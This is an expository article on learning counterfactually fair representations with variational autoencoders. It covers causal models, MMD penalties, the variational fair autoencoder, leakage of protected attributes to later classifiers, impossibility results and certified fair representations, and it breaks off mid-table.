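# Variational autoencoders for counterfactually fair representations, and where latent-variable fairness methods fail

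## Background: causal models, variational autoencoders and counterfactual fairness

Lenders, insurers, courts and hospitals use statistical models to predict outcomes, such as whether a person will repay a loan, from recorded data about that person. Algorithmic fairness is the study of how such predictions treat people who differ in race, sex, age or another *protected attribute* (A), a characteristic that should not influence the decision. The other recorded features are X, the outcome is Y, and the prediction is Ŷ.

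One family of methods assumes that hidden factors, such as a driver's temperament or a student's ability, help to produce X, that these factors are unrelated to A, and that a model can infer them from the data. The hidden factors are called *latent variables* and written U. The predictor uses their inferred values, called the *representation*, instead of the raw features. Many of these methods infer U with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The usual aim is *counterfactual fairness*, which roughly means that a person should get the same prediction they would have got had they belonged to a different group.

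### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The simplest way to keep A out of a decision is to drop its column from the data. This approach, called fairness through unawareness, fails because other features carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) rejected it for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Lenders still face the problem. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can stand in for the attribute a lender removed. Such a feature is called a *proxy*. Sometimes a combination of features reveals A when no single feature does. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, give the example of browsing history, which can reveal gender this way, and they measure the strength of proxies by training a classifier to predict A from all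 the other features.

Deleting the proxies as well reduces accuracy. In Sharma's hypothetical case, the length of someone's credit history is useful to a lender but also indicates the person's age. If A has influenced every feature, deleting the proxies leaves nothing to predict from.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the criterion, gives a car insurance example in which deleting race from the inputs does harm. An insurer wants to predict each driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressive driving, U, is unrecorded; it causes accidents and also makes people more likely to prefer red cars, X. People of a certain race, A, are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that ignores race and sets prices by car colour therefore overcharges drivers of that race.

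An invented example shows the size of the effect. Let X = 2A + U be a score for how strongly a driver prefers red, and let the accident rate be Y = U. Half of the drivers have A = 1 and half have A = 0, and U has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The covariance of X and Y is then 1 and the variance of X is 2, so a linear regression of Y on X alone gives Ŷ = (X − 1)/2. If two drivers from different groups are equally aggressive, they have the same accident rate, but the one with A = 1 scores two points higher on X and so gets a predicted rate one point higher. If the regression also includes race, it gives Ŷ = X − 2A = U, and the two drivers get the same prediction because the coefficient of −2 on A cancels the effect of A on X.

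This repair works only because A has no causal path to Y. In a second example from the same paper, X is a person's neighbourhood, which depends on race through segregated housing, and Y is recorded arrests, which heavier policing increases in some neighbourhoods. If the toy equation becomes Y = U + X, the regression on X and A fits the data perfectly, with Ŷ = 2U + 2A, so race again shifts the prediction by two points even though the regression includes A. In both examples, the modeller needs U.

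### Structural causal models and one worked counterfactual

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which. The red-car graph is A → X ← U → Y. A *descendant* of A is any variable reachable from A along the arrows, so X is a descendant of A, but U and Y are not. A *structural causal model* adds equations to the graph and a probability distribution for the unobserved factors. Kusner and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, which has a set of background variables U that no observed variable causes, a set of observed variables V, and a set of functions F, one per observed variable, that compute each from its direct causes. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value.

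The equations let us compute what a person's record would have looked like had A been different. Suppose a driver has A = 1 and X = 5 in the model X = 2A + U.

1. Abduction: infer the background factor from the record. U = 5 − 2 × 1 = 3.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with A = 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with the same U. X = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

So this driver would have scored 3. A driver with A = 0 and the same X = 5 has U = 5 and would have scored 7 with A = 1. The two drivers have the same features but different latents, so comparing people from different groups who share the same X does not answer the counterfactual question.

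The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that these steps *define* a counterfactual in a structural causal model, and that the answer depends heavily on the model's details, including how the noise enters. Suppose, for example, that X = 2A + U + e, where U and the extra noise e are both standard normal. For the first driver, abduction now determines only the sum U + e = 3, and the distribution of U given the record is normal with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. A modeller who holds e fixed along with U still gets a counterfactual X of exactly 3. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, instead draw fresh noise because they see it as outside disturbance, such as a distracting neighbour on the evening a student did the homework. With fresh noise, the driver's counterfactual X has mean 1.5 and variance 1.5.

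### The definition and the non-descendant lemma

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every record (x, a) and every other value a′ that A can take,

$$\hat{Y}_{a}(U) \overset{d}{=} \hat{Y}_{a'}(U), \qquad U \sim p(u \mid x, a).$$

The subscript a′ means "after setting A to a′ and recomputing", and the sign between the two sides means "has the same distribution as". Both sides use the U inferred by abduction from the same actual record, so the formula compares a person with their own counterfactual. For the driver with A = 1 and X = 5, the colour-only predictor (X − 1)/2 violates the formula because it gives 2 in the actual world and 1 in the counterfactual one. The predictor X − 2A satisfies it for this driver, giving 3 in both.

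Counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy, so a predictor that gives everyone the same number satisfies it. It is also stricter than requiring that switching A leave the average prediction unchanged. Kusner and colleagues point out that, under that weaker requirement, half of the people may still suffer strong discrimination while the other half gain from it.

**Any function of non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair**, which gives a sufficient condition that avoids checking the formula for each person. To prove it, let W be a non-descendant of A. Abduction uses only the actual record, so the distribution over U is the same whichever value A is then set to. The action step changes only the equation for A. The equations for W and for every variable that feeds into it do not contain A or any descendant of A, since otherwise W would itself be a descendant. So for each value of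 U, the prediction step returns the same W under a and under a′, and any function of W has the same distribution in both worlds, as the formula requires.

The converse is false, because the predictor X − 2A uses a descendant of A but is still fair, since the influence of A cancels. This only works with the right coefficient, which isn't needed if the predictor avoids descendants of A. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) turns the lemma into practical advice by recommending that the predictor be built from any variable that A does not cause.

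The lemma has a loophole if A is only a child's race. The mother's race is a cause of the child's race, not an effect, so the lemma permits a predictor that uses the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues respond that the problem is the choice of A, which should also include the causes of the protected attribute.

A more basic objection is that nobody can intervene on race or sex, so "had A been different" may be meaningless. The same authors reply that such an intervention is shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, some of which people can make, as when experimenters randomise the names on job applications. That seems good enough for perceived race on a form. The shorthand is less clear when A has shaped someone's schooling and neighbourhood from birth, which is also when the counterfactual record differs most from the real one.

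The lemma explains the appeal of latent variables. In many problems, A influences most or all of the recorded features, as in Kusner and colleagues' study of law school grades. But the background variables U are non-descendants of A by definition, so any function g(U) satisfies the lemma's condition. The paper ranks three options by how much they assume. The first uses only recorded non-descendants. The second postulates latent causes of the recorded features, linked to them by probability distributions, and infers those causes. The third assumes deterministic equations such as X = f(A) + e, so that each person's e is what remains of X after subtracting the part that A predicts. Stronger assumptions let the predictor use more information.

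Two non-causal criteria are often discussed alongside counterfactual fairness. *Demographic parity* requires the prediction Ŷ to have the same distribution in every group defined by A. *Equalized odds* requires Ŷ to be independent of A among people with the same true outcome Y, which for yes-or-no outcomes means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds, object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, and that the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor whenever Y is correlated with A. Equalized odds always allows the perfect predictor, but this is an advantage only if Y is itself a fair record, which it is not in the policing example. Both criteria also depend only on the joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ, and Hardt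 and colleagues proved that no test based only on this distribution can distinguish certain causal structures that call for different judgments about fairness. Counterfactual fairness can distinguish them, but it requires someone to supply a causal model.

### Variational autoencoders

With one feature and a known equation, abduction is a subtraction. With fifty features and unknown equations, a modeller has to learn the equations and infer U at the same time. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) as a general method for problems of this shape, with no thought of fairness. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2016), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, passed A to both of its networks, which gives the following parts:

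- The *prior* p(u) is the assumed distribution of the latents before anyone looks at a record, usually independent standard normals. It is the same for every group.
- The *decoder* p(x | u, a) is a neural network that takes latents and a value of A and outputs a distribution over the features. It plays the part of the structural equation for X.
- The *encoder* q(u | x, a) is a network that takes a record and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent. It performs the abduction.

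The encoder is there because exact abduction is out of reach. Bayes' rule would give p(u | x, a), but only after dividing by p(x | a), an integral over all possible latents that has no workable formula once the decoder is a neural network. So the encoder approximates the answer, and training rests on an identity that holds for any encoder whatever:

$$\log p(x \mid a) = \underbrace{E_{q}[\log p(x \mid u, a)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(u \mid x, a)\,\|\,p(u))}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}(q(u \mid x, a)\,\|\,p(u \mid x, a)).$$

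KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The last term can't be computed because it contains the intractable posterior, but since it can't be negative, the rest is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. The ELBO's first term rewards reconstruction by measuring how probable the real features are under the decoder, given latents drawn from the encoder. Its other term penalizes inferred latents that stray from the prior.

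The example is again the driver with A = 1 and X = 5, in the noisy model X = 2A + U + e. If the decoder is already correct, the log-probability of this record is −3.516, and three possible encoder outputs compare as follows.

| Encoder output for U | Reconstruction | KL penalty | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1.5, variance 0.5 (the exact posterior) | −2.294 | 1.222 | −3.516 |
| Mean 0, variance 1 (the prior, ignoring the record) | −5.919 | 0 | −5.919 |
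| Mean 3, variance 0.01 (nearly certain) | −0.924 | 6.308 | −7.232 |

The ELBO equals the record's log-probability when the encoder gives the exact posterior, and it is lower for the other encoders. The nearly certain encoder reconstructs the record best but has the lowest ELBO, because its distribution is so far from the prior. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability is exactly the error of the approximate posterior, so raising the ELBO improves both the encoder and the decoder.

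Training does this by gradient steps over batches of records. Drawing u directly at random blocks the gradient, so Kingma and Welling drew ε from a standard normal and set u = μ + σε, which keeps the randomness outside the quantities that training adjusts. One draw per record was enough in their experiments, with batches of 100.

### Comparing the latents of two groups

The prior makes U independent of A in the assumed model, but the encoder's output can still depend on A. In the noiseless toy example, an encoder could output 2A + U, which equals X, and the decoder could then reconstruct the record perfectly without A as a separate input. A predictor that uses this latent is equivalent to the colour-only insurer. The KL penalty discourages this solution but does not rule it out.

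For this reason many systems add an *independence penalty*, a training term that compares the distribution of inferred U over all members of one group (the *group-averaged latent*) with that of another. The common yardstick is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed for deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The idea is to compute many summary statistics of each set, average them within the set, and take the distance between the averages. If the only statistic is the value itself, MMD compares means. Adding the square brings in variances. A similarity function k(u, v), the *kernel*, makes it possible to use infinitely many statistics without listing them:

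$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(u,u')] + E[k(v,v')] - 2E[k(u,v)],$$

where u and u′ are independent draws from one group and v and v′ from the other. In words: the average similarity within each group, minus twice the average similarity between them. Take the samples {−1, 1} and {0, 0}, and the Gaussian kernel k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²). Both means are 0, so a comparison of means finds no difference. The within-group averages, counting each point's similarity to itself, are 0.509 and 1, the between-group average is 0.368, and the squared MMD is about 0.77.

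Gretton and colleagues prove that with a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the population maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Their example compares a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances. The kernel detects the Laplace's sharper peak and heavier tails, which a kernel that compares only means and variances would miss.

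A zero MMD is a property of groups, but counterfactual fairness is defined for individuals, so an independence penalty cannot establish it without assumptions from the causal model. For example, randomly shuffling the inferred latents among the members of one group leaves the MMD unchanged, even though nearly everyone now has somebody else's U.

### The recipe and its assumptions

For most systems in this literature, the modeller assumes a causal graph and fits a model to infer U for each person. The modeller can then train the predictor on U and any recorded non-descendants of A. In Kusner and colleagues' version, the modeller draws several samples of U for each training record, fits the predictor to all of them, and for a new person averages the predictions over that person's possible values of U. Alternatively, the modeller can keep the inferred U, switch A, and decode the record the person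 would have had. The modeller then compares the predictions on the real and generated records, either to audit an existing predictor or to penalise differences while training a new one.

Four separate things have to be true for this to work, and they fail in different ways.

The causal graph has to be correct. If group membership affects how people drive, for instance through the roads they learned on, there is an arrow from A to U, so U is a descendant of A and the lemma no longer covers it. A *confounder*, a common cause of A and X, creates a different problem because the model treats a mere correlation between them as the effect of A. Generali Lince and colleagues note that complete causal graphs are often unavailable.

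The equations must also have the right form, and data give limited help in choosing it. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even if we could run experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations match the same observations. These sets can disagree about the counterfactuals, as *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) also notes.

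The inference also has to be accurate. Nobody can compute the encoder's error term in the identity, so we cannot tell from a reasonably good ELBO how much of the shortfall comes from bad abduction and how much from a decoder that fits the data poorly.

Last, the latent has to correspond to the real background factors. This depends on whether U is *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions together fix it to a single value. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the causal quantity of interest is identifiable, and requires only a latent that matches the true one up to shifting and linear rescaling. This does not harm a predictor if everyone gets the same shift, since a regression on 3U + 1 is as good as one on U. If the shift differs by group, the representation again contains information about A. Many papers on counterfactuals skip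 the issue, according to *CEPAE* (2026), which cites an impossibility result for multidimensional background variables. It acknowledges that the result also applies to its own method, but argues that approximate counterfactuals may be good enough for some uses. Generali Lince and colleagues instead assume a known function that recovers U exactly from X and A.

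## The variational fair autoencoder and what later classifiers recover

Many latent-variable fairness methods derive from the variational fair autoencoder (VFAE) of Louizos and colleagues. They wanted to learn a representation that removes one chosen variable and keeps as much other information as possible, which any later predictor could then use. The variable could be a protected attribute or a nuisance variable, such as the lighting in a photograph. They did not present the VFAE as a causal model.

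### The model and its objective

The basic model has the prior, decoder and encoder introduced earlier. U and A are independent and together produce X, as in the red-car graph without the accident rate. The decoder receives A directly, so it can reconstruct X even if U contains no information about A.

A latent trained only to rebuild X may be of little use for predicting Y. Louizos and colleagues warn that when A and Y are correlated, it can even turn out random with respect to Y. They therefore added a semi-supervised version, which learns from records with and without a known outcome and has two layers of latents:

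1. Y and a latent U₂ arise independently.
2. Y and U₂ together produce another latent, U₁.
3. U₁ and A together produce X.

The predictor uses U₁, which carries information about Y because Y helps to produce it. U₂ accounts for the differences in U₁ that Y leaves unexplained. The encoder works backwards: it infers U₁ from X and A, predicts Y from U₁, and then infers U₂ from U₁ and Y. If a record has no outcome, the predicted Y stands in for it. Training maximises

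$$\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{labelled}} + \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \alpha\,E_q[\log q(y \mid u_1)] - \beta\,\mathrm{MMD}^2,$$

where α weights the accuracy of the predicted outcome and β weights the independence penalty. Louizos and colleagues kept α at 1 on their fairness datasets because A and Y were correlated there, and chose β on validation data.

### Which distributions the penalty matches

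The encoder gives each person a distribution over U₁. Averaging over the N_a members of group a gives the group-averaged latent,

$$q(u_1 \mid A = a) = \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} q(u_1 \mid x_i, a),$$

and the penalty is the squared MMD between q(u₁ | A = 0) and q(u₁ | A = 1). With more than two groups, it compares each group's average with the average for everyone. It never compares a person's latent with the one the encoder would infer from that person's counterfactual record. It also does not compare the groups among people with the same outcome, as equalized odds would require.

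If the two averaged distributions match exactly, any predictor that sees only a draw of U₁ satisfies demographic parity in that population. (Whether the causal graph justifies forcing the match is disputed.) In practice the match is approximate. Louizos and colleagues estimated the MMD from 500 random features on batches of 100 records, and two different distributions can have the same average for each of the 500 features.

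The penalty is necessary because Y and A are independent in the model but correlated in all three fairness datasets. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of the other have Y = 1, and the encoder puts U₁ at 1 for those people and at −1 for everyone else. The group means are then −0.4 and −0.8, so U₁ contains information about A because it predicts Y well. Removing that difference reduces accuracy. If the groups are of equal size, a yes-or-no predictor with the same positive rate in both must be wrong about at least 10% of people, however informative the features are.

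### Results on Adult, German and Health

The three fairness datasets came from earlier work.

| Dataset | Records | Outcome Y | Attribute A |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | Good or bad credit rating | Sex |
| Adult | 45,222 | More than $50,000 | Age |
| Health | 147,473 | Any hospital stay in the next year | Age |

The sensitive attribute for Adult is slightly uncertain because the paper's text names age, but its plot of the Adult latents labels the groups male and female.

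To measure leakage, Louizos and colleagues trained two new classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, to predict A from U₁. Logistic regression can draw only a straight boundary between groups, while a random forest combines many decision trees and can find more complicated boundaries. They compared the classifiers' accuracy with chance, such as the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. They reported the results for these datasets in bar charts and prose, without a table of figures.

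"The Variational Fair Autoencoder" compares the VFAE with a version lacking the penalty and with Learning Fair Representations (LFR), a 2013 method that assigns people to clusters so that each cluster draws about equally on both groups. On the Adult dataset, LFR had both the highest accuracy on Y and the smallest gap in predictions between groups. But the random forest could still recover A from LFR's representation, and the paper concludes that the VFAE removed more information about A. The paper also explains how an approach like LFR's can leak A. If cluster membership is always 0 or 1 for one group and somewhere in between for the other, both groups can have the same average membership even though the individual values reveal the group.

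On German, neither classifier recovered A from any of the representations, and adding the penalty left accuracy on Y about the same. On Health, both classifiers beat chance at predicting A without the penalty, but only the random forest did with it. The outcome results for Health are uninformative, because only 15% of patients were admitted and every method seemed to predict "no admission" for everybody. That prediction is 85% accurate and satisfies demographic parity whatever the representation contains.

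Louizos and colleagues did report numbers for two tasks outside fairness. In the first, Y was the sentiment of an Amazon review and A was its product category, one of two. Across twelve pairings of categories, the random forest recovered A with 53.3% to 56.2% accuracy and logistic regression with 56.2% to 59.9%, where chance would give 50%. In the second, Y was the identity of the person in a photograph and A was one of five lighting directions.

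| Face photographs | Lighting, random forest | Lighting, logistic regression | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.2% | 96.1% | 78% |
| VFAE latent | 43.5% | 56.5% | 84.6% |

Removing lighting information made people easier to identify, which makes sense because lighting has nothing to do with identity. But a random guess among five lighting directions is right only 20% of the time, so the representation still contained a good deal of information about A, the lighting direction, even in a case where removing it didn't make identification less accurate.

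### Why failure to recover A proves little

On Health, the random forest recovered information that logistic regression missed, but logistic regression did better on all twelve Amazon pairings. One classifier's failure to recover the information, even a "strong" classifier's, therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

A classifier can fail to detect the difference between the samples from the MMD example, {−1, 1} and {0, 0}. Logistic regression on U fits a flat line and stays at chance, but it separates the groups perfectly when also given U². Checking latents one at a time can also miss information about A. If two latents are each 1 or −1 at random, and A = 1 only when they agree, then neither latent alone carries information about A, although together they determine it. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove a general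 version for equalized odds, in which adding one harmless feature to a harmless set can raise the worst possible unfairness from 0 to 1.

A short calculation connects leakage to unfair decisions. Call any classifier that predicts A from the representation an *adversary*, and score it by *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy in the two groups, so that chance is 50%. Now suppose a lender uses the representation to approve 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. Anyone can turn the lender's model into an adversary by guessing group 1 for everyone it approves and group 0 for everyone it rejects. This guess is right for 60% of each group. In general, if h* is the best possible adversary, any yes-or-no predictor g satisfies

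$$\text{gap in positive rates of } g \;\le\; 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy of } h^{*} - 1.$$

The ceiling depends on the best possible adversary, but a test measures only the one that somebody trained. If that adversary scores 52%, some later predictor can have a gap of at least 4 points, and the largest possible gap remains unknown.

### New classifiers on cleaned representations

The problem is most visible in *adversarial training*, an alternative to the MMD penalty in which the encoder is trained to make a jointly trained adversary fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used it to hide writers' demographic attributes. By the end of training, the adversary performed at chance on held-out data. But a new classifier trained on the finished encodings predicted the attributes substantially better than chance, across several tasks,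 attributes and datasets. The encoder had learned to make one adversary fail, which is easier than removing the information. Elazar and Goldberg therefore advise against relying on adversarial training for invariance.

In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018), Moyer, Gao and colleagues replaced the adversary with an information-theoretic objective that they optimised directly. Their method matched or beat adversarial methods, and they found that adversarial training was sometimes counter-productive. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) cites six studies in which stronger adversaries recovered attributes that adversarial training had supposedly removed.

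In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became steadily less correlated with the true attribute during training, but a separate logistic regression still recovered considerable information about that attribute. This is a worse failure than one that only an elaborate attack would expose, because logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers.

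Testers now often frame the problem as an attack. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), the attacker has the representation of an audio clip but not the recording, and trains a lightweight classifier to predict the speaker's gender or identity. The paper defines leakage as the mutual information between the representation U and the attribute A, I(U; A) = H(A) − H(A | U), where H(A) is the uncertainty about A and H(A | U) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing U. It scores gender predictions by balanced accuracy and repeats each experiment over several random splits. A lightweight classifier can show that the information is present, but its failure would be only weak evidence that the information is absent.

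Withholding A from training is not enough either. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) finds that unsupervised representations trained without attributes such as age or income still arrange the data along those attributes. This matters for clustering and visualisation, where people use the layout directly, without a predictor that an auditor could check.

However, leakage does not necessarily mean that a model uses A. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) varied how often A and Y went together in an image classifier's training data, then tested how well a linear classifier could recover A from its internal features. A model trained on balanced data leaked about as much as the biased models, although it performed much better on its worst group. Deleting the direction that encoded A did not change the biased models' classification performance.

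These findings are compatible because how much leakage matters depends on who will use the representation. Lechner and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants to discriminate, from one who cares only about accuracy. Protecting against the malicious user requires every possible predictor to be fair, so any leakage matters. If the user cares only about accuracy, leakage matters only if A helps to predict Y. But A often does help in lending and medicine, and the VFAE was supposed to ensure fairness for any later predictor.

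### The flexibly fair VAE

A VFAE user has to choose A before training. The encoder also needs each new person's A, but the law may bar a lender from collecting it. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) points out that Louizos and colleagues assumed A is always given. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) addressed both limitations with the flexibly fair VAE (FFVAE), which needs the attributes only during training and lets the user decide afterwards which ones to remove.

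The FFVAE splits U into general coordinates, u_gen, and one reserved coordinate r_j for each protected attribute A_j. The encoder infers all of them from X alone. The objective to maximise is

$$E_q[\log p(x \mid u) + \alpha \log p(a \mid r)] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(u)\,\Big\|\,q(u_{\text{gen}})\prod_j q(r_j)\Big) - \mathrm{KL}(q(u \mid x)\,\|\,p(u)).$$

The first and last terms make up the ordinary ELBO. The α term rewards each r_j for predicting its own attribute, and the γ term penalises statistical dependence among the reserved coordinates and between them and u_gen. If training succeeds, deleting r_j or replacing it with noise removes information about A_j from the representation. Deleting several coordinates removes the information that identifies subgroups defined by several attributes, such as older women. Giving each factor its own coordinate is called *disentanglement*.

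The two requirements conflict when the attributes are correlated. If r₁ tracks A₁ closely and r₂ tracks A₂ closely, r₁ and r₂ cannot be independent, and deleting r₁ leaves some information about A₁ in r₂. Creager and colleagues note that the disentanglement literature offers little guidance on this case.

In the FFVAE tests, the encoder was frozen, the relevant coordinates were deleted, and a new neural network was trained on separate data to predict an outcome that the encoder had never seen. The clearest success was on synthetic images of white shapes, in which shape and horizontal position had been deliberately correlated. The task was to predict position without discriminating by shape. The comparison methods were ordinary disentangling VAEs with the latent most correlated with shape deleted. They reduced the gap in positive predictions between shapes by at most about 0.05, while the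 FFVAE removed almost all of it and lost very little accuracy.

The FFVAE had more difficulty with real data. One dataset described 1,994 neighbourhoods, with violent crime as Y. The attributes, all somewhat correlated, were the percentage of Black residents, their average income, and the percentage of residents who did not speak English well. The FFVAE was generally more accurate than the alternatives, but not for every combination of attributes. A second dataset contained more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The task was to predict heavy makeup, and the attributes were "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male". Neither the FFVAE nor a standard disentangling VAE was consistently better. For people labelled neither chubby nor wearing glasses, no FFVAE setting produced a small gap.

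In the photograph experiment, Creager and colleagues found that training the predictor on the encoder's mean for each latent, rather than on a random draw, made predictions more accurate but greatly widened the gap between groups. Louizos and colleagues had also used draws because the extra noise helped with invariance. So some of the apparent removal of A is only noise that obscures it. Suppose the encoder's mean is 0 for everyone in one group and 0.5 for everyone in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. From one draw per person, the best adversary can identify the group with 60% balanced accuracy. This rises to 99% with the average of 100 draws and 100% with the means themselves. Anyone who has the encoder and the original record can compute the means, so the protection depends on releasing only a few draws.

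### Disentanglement when nobody records A

Sometimes A is missing even during training. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) asked whether disentanglement helps in that case. They reused 12,600 VAE-based models from an earlier study by some of the same authors, who had trained them without labels on seven image datasets with known factors, such as an object's shape, size and colour. For each model, they used each factor in turn as the outcome Y and every other factor as the protected attribute A, which gave more than 90,000 predictors. To score unfairness, they measured the *total variation* between the overall distribution of predictions and the distribution for each value of A, then averaged over the values of A. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

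Unfairness reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven datasets, even though the factors were independent of each other and A and Y were therefore uncorrelated. For example, suppose Y and A are independent coin flips, and X = 1 if at least one of them is 1. The best predictor of Y from X predicts 1 when X = 1 and 0 when X = 0. Everyone with A = 1 then gets a positive prediction, compared with half of those with A = 0. Locatello and colleagues prove that even a predictor with the exact probabilities of Y given X can violate demographic parity in this way. They add that in such cases there may be no representation that allows predictions to be both good and fair.

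Five of the six disentanglement scores tested were consistently correlated with lower unfairness. Part of the reason is that disentangled representations also gave more accurate predictions. Comparing each model with the five closest to it in accuracy weakened the correlation, but it mostly remained, with exceptions on two datasets. The most accurate predictor was also fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time.

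Applying that last figure to lending or hiring would be risky. A perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity when A and Y are independent, but accuracy and parity conflict when the two are correlated. Locatello and colleagues leave dependent factors to future work and caution that the correlations they report might change with a different set of models. The score is also a group measure, so it can miss changes to individuals that cancel out across the group.

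### Impossibility results

Could a better method deliver a representation that is fair for every later use? Lechner and colleagues proved that none can, in two ways.

The first result is that any representation that allows a non-constant predictor is unfair, as measured by demographic parity, for some population. If a predictor does not give everyone the same answer, some people in one group get a 1 and some people in the other get a 0. This is true even if everyone in one group gets the same answer, because someone in the other group must then get the opposite one. In a population made up of equal numbers of these two sets of people, the gap in positive rates between the groups is 100 points.

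That population is extreme, but ordinary changes can also create a gap between groups. Suppose a latent equals 1 for half of each group in the training data, and a university admits applicants for whom it equals 1. Both groups are then admitted at the same rate. If a recruitment campaign brings in more such applicants from one group, so that the latent equals 1 for 80% of its applicants, the gap in admission rates becomes 30 points. The gap depends on the mix of applicants within each group. Lechner and colleagues also give an example in which the group sizes change, from 10,000 and 20,000 people in the training set to 80 and 37 applicants at a bank branch. But demographic parity compares rates, so by their own definition a change in group sizes alone would be harmless.

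The other result concerns equalized odds for two tasks in the same population. Say a hospital wants one representation from which it can perfectly predict both readmission and kidney disease. A malicious user could take the readmission predictor and use it to make decisions about kidney disease. For this to satisfy equalized odds, readmission must be equally common in both groups among people with kidney disease, and also among people without it. Swapping the tasks gives the same conditions in reverse. Together they force the joint distribution of the two outcomes to be the same in both groups, so each outcome must be equally common in both. If either is more common in one group, no such representation exists. (The argument fails if the two outcomes are identical or exact opposites.)

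*Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a representation can guarantee seven notions of group fairness at once. The guarantee is exact only when the notions do not conflict with one another, and approximate otherwise.

Lechner and colleagues explain why so many earlier papers reported success. In those papers, the designer of the representation had data from the same population in which fairness was later measured, which makes demographic parity possible. The VFAE experiments met this condition because Louizos and colleagues split each fairness dataset into training and test records. Creager and colleagues had listed other fairness criteria and changing populations as open problems, and Lechner and colleagues present their theorems as negative answers to both.

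### Guarantees against any later predictor

For a fixed population, a guarantee has to bound the accuracy of the best possible adversary. This is hard with continuous latents because that accuracy depends on the exact distributions of U in the two groups, which nobody can compute for a neural network encoder. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by limiting the encoder to a finite number of outputs, called cells. Everyone in the same cell gets the same representation, so the best adversary guesses whichever group is relatively more common there.

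Suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0 and 30%, 30% and 40% of group 1. The best adversary has a balanced accuracy of (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 60%, so no predictor can have a gap above 20 points. A lender that approves only applicants in the last cell reaches that limit, because it approves 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 0.

In practice, FARE estimates the cell shares from a sample, so it computes confidence limits for the group sizes, the mix in each cell and the average over cells, and combines them into an upper bound that holds with 95% confidence. This bound, called a certificate, requires no assumption about the shape of the data distribution or the type of later predictor. The cells are the leaves of a decision tree, whose splits are chosen to make the leaves informative about Y and evenly mixed in A. One six-cell tree for income data had a cell for people over 24 with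 at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. A person can read and question such a rule, unlike a VAE's latents.

Jovanović and colleagues tested a fairness certificate on the Health data, using a representation that allowed 79.3% accuracy. A small neural network trained on the representation had a gap of 26.2 points, below the certified upper bound of 39.1. They then trained 24 more classifiers of various types, half of them to be as unfair as possible. All had gaps below 39.1 points, but some had larger gaps than the first network, including some trained only for accuracy. Testing only the first network would therefore have understated how unfair a classifier using this representation could be.

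They criticize earlier guarantees as unreliable on real data. In *Fair Representation* and in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), the bound is mathematically sound but contains a quantity that nobody can compute, so training uses an approximation. *Fair Normalizing Flows* also offers a guarantee against any adversary, but it depends on a reliable estimate of the distribution of X, which requires restrictive assumptions.

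FARE's best accuracy was up to 1.5 points below that of predictors trained on the raw data, and its certificates were loose when its representations were reused for new tasks. These tasks were to predict five groups of medical conditions in the Health data. For each group, the most accurate predictor was selected first from those with a measured gap of at most 20 points, then from those with a gap of at most 5.

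| Condition code | Accuracy, gap ≤ 20 | Certificate | Accuracy, gap ≤ 5 | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIS | 79.3% | 73 | 78.7% | 57 |
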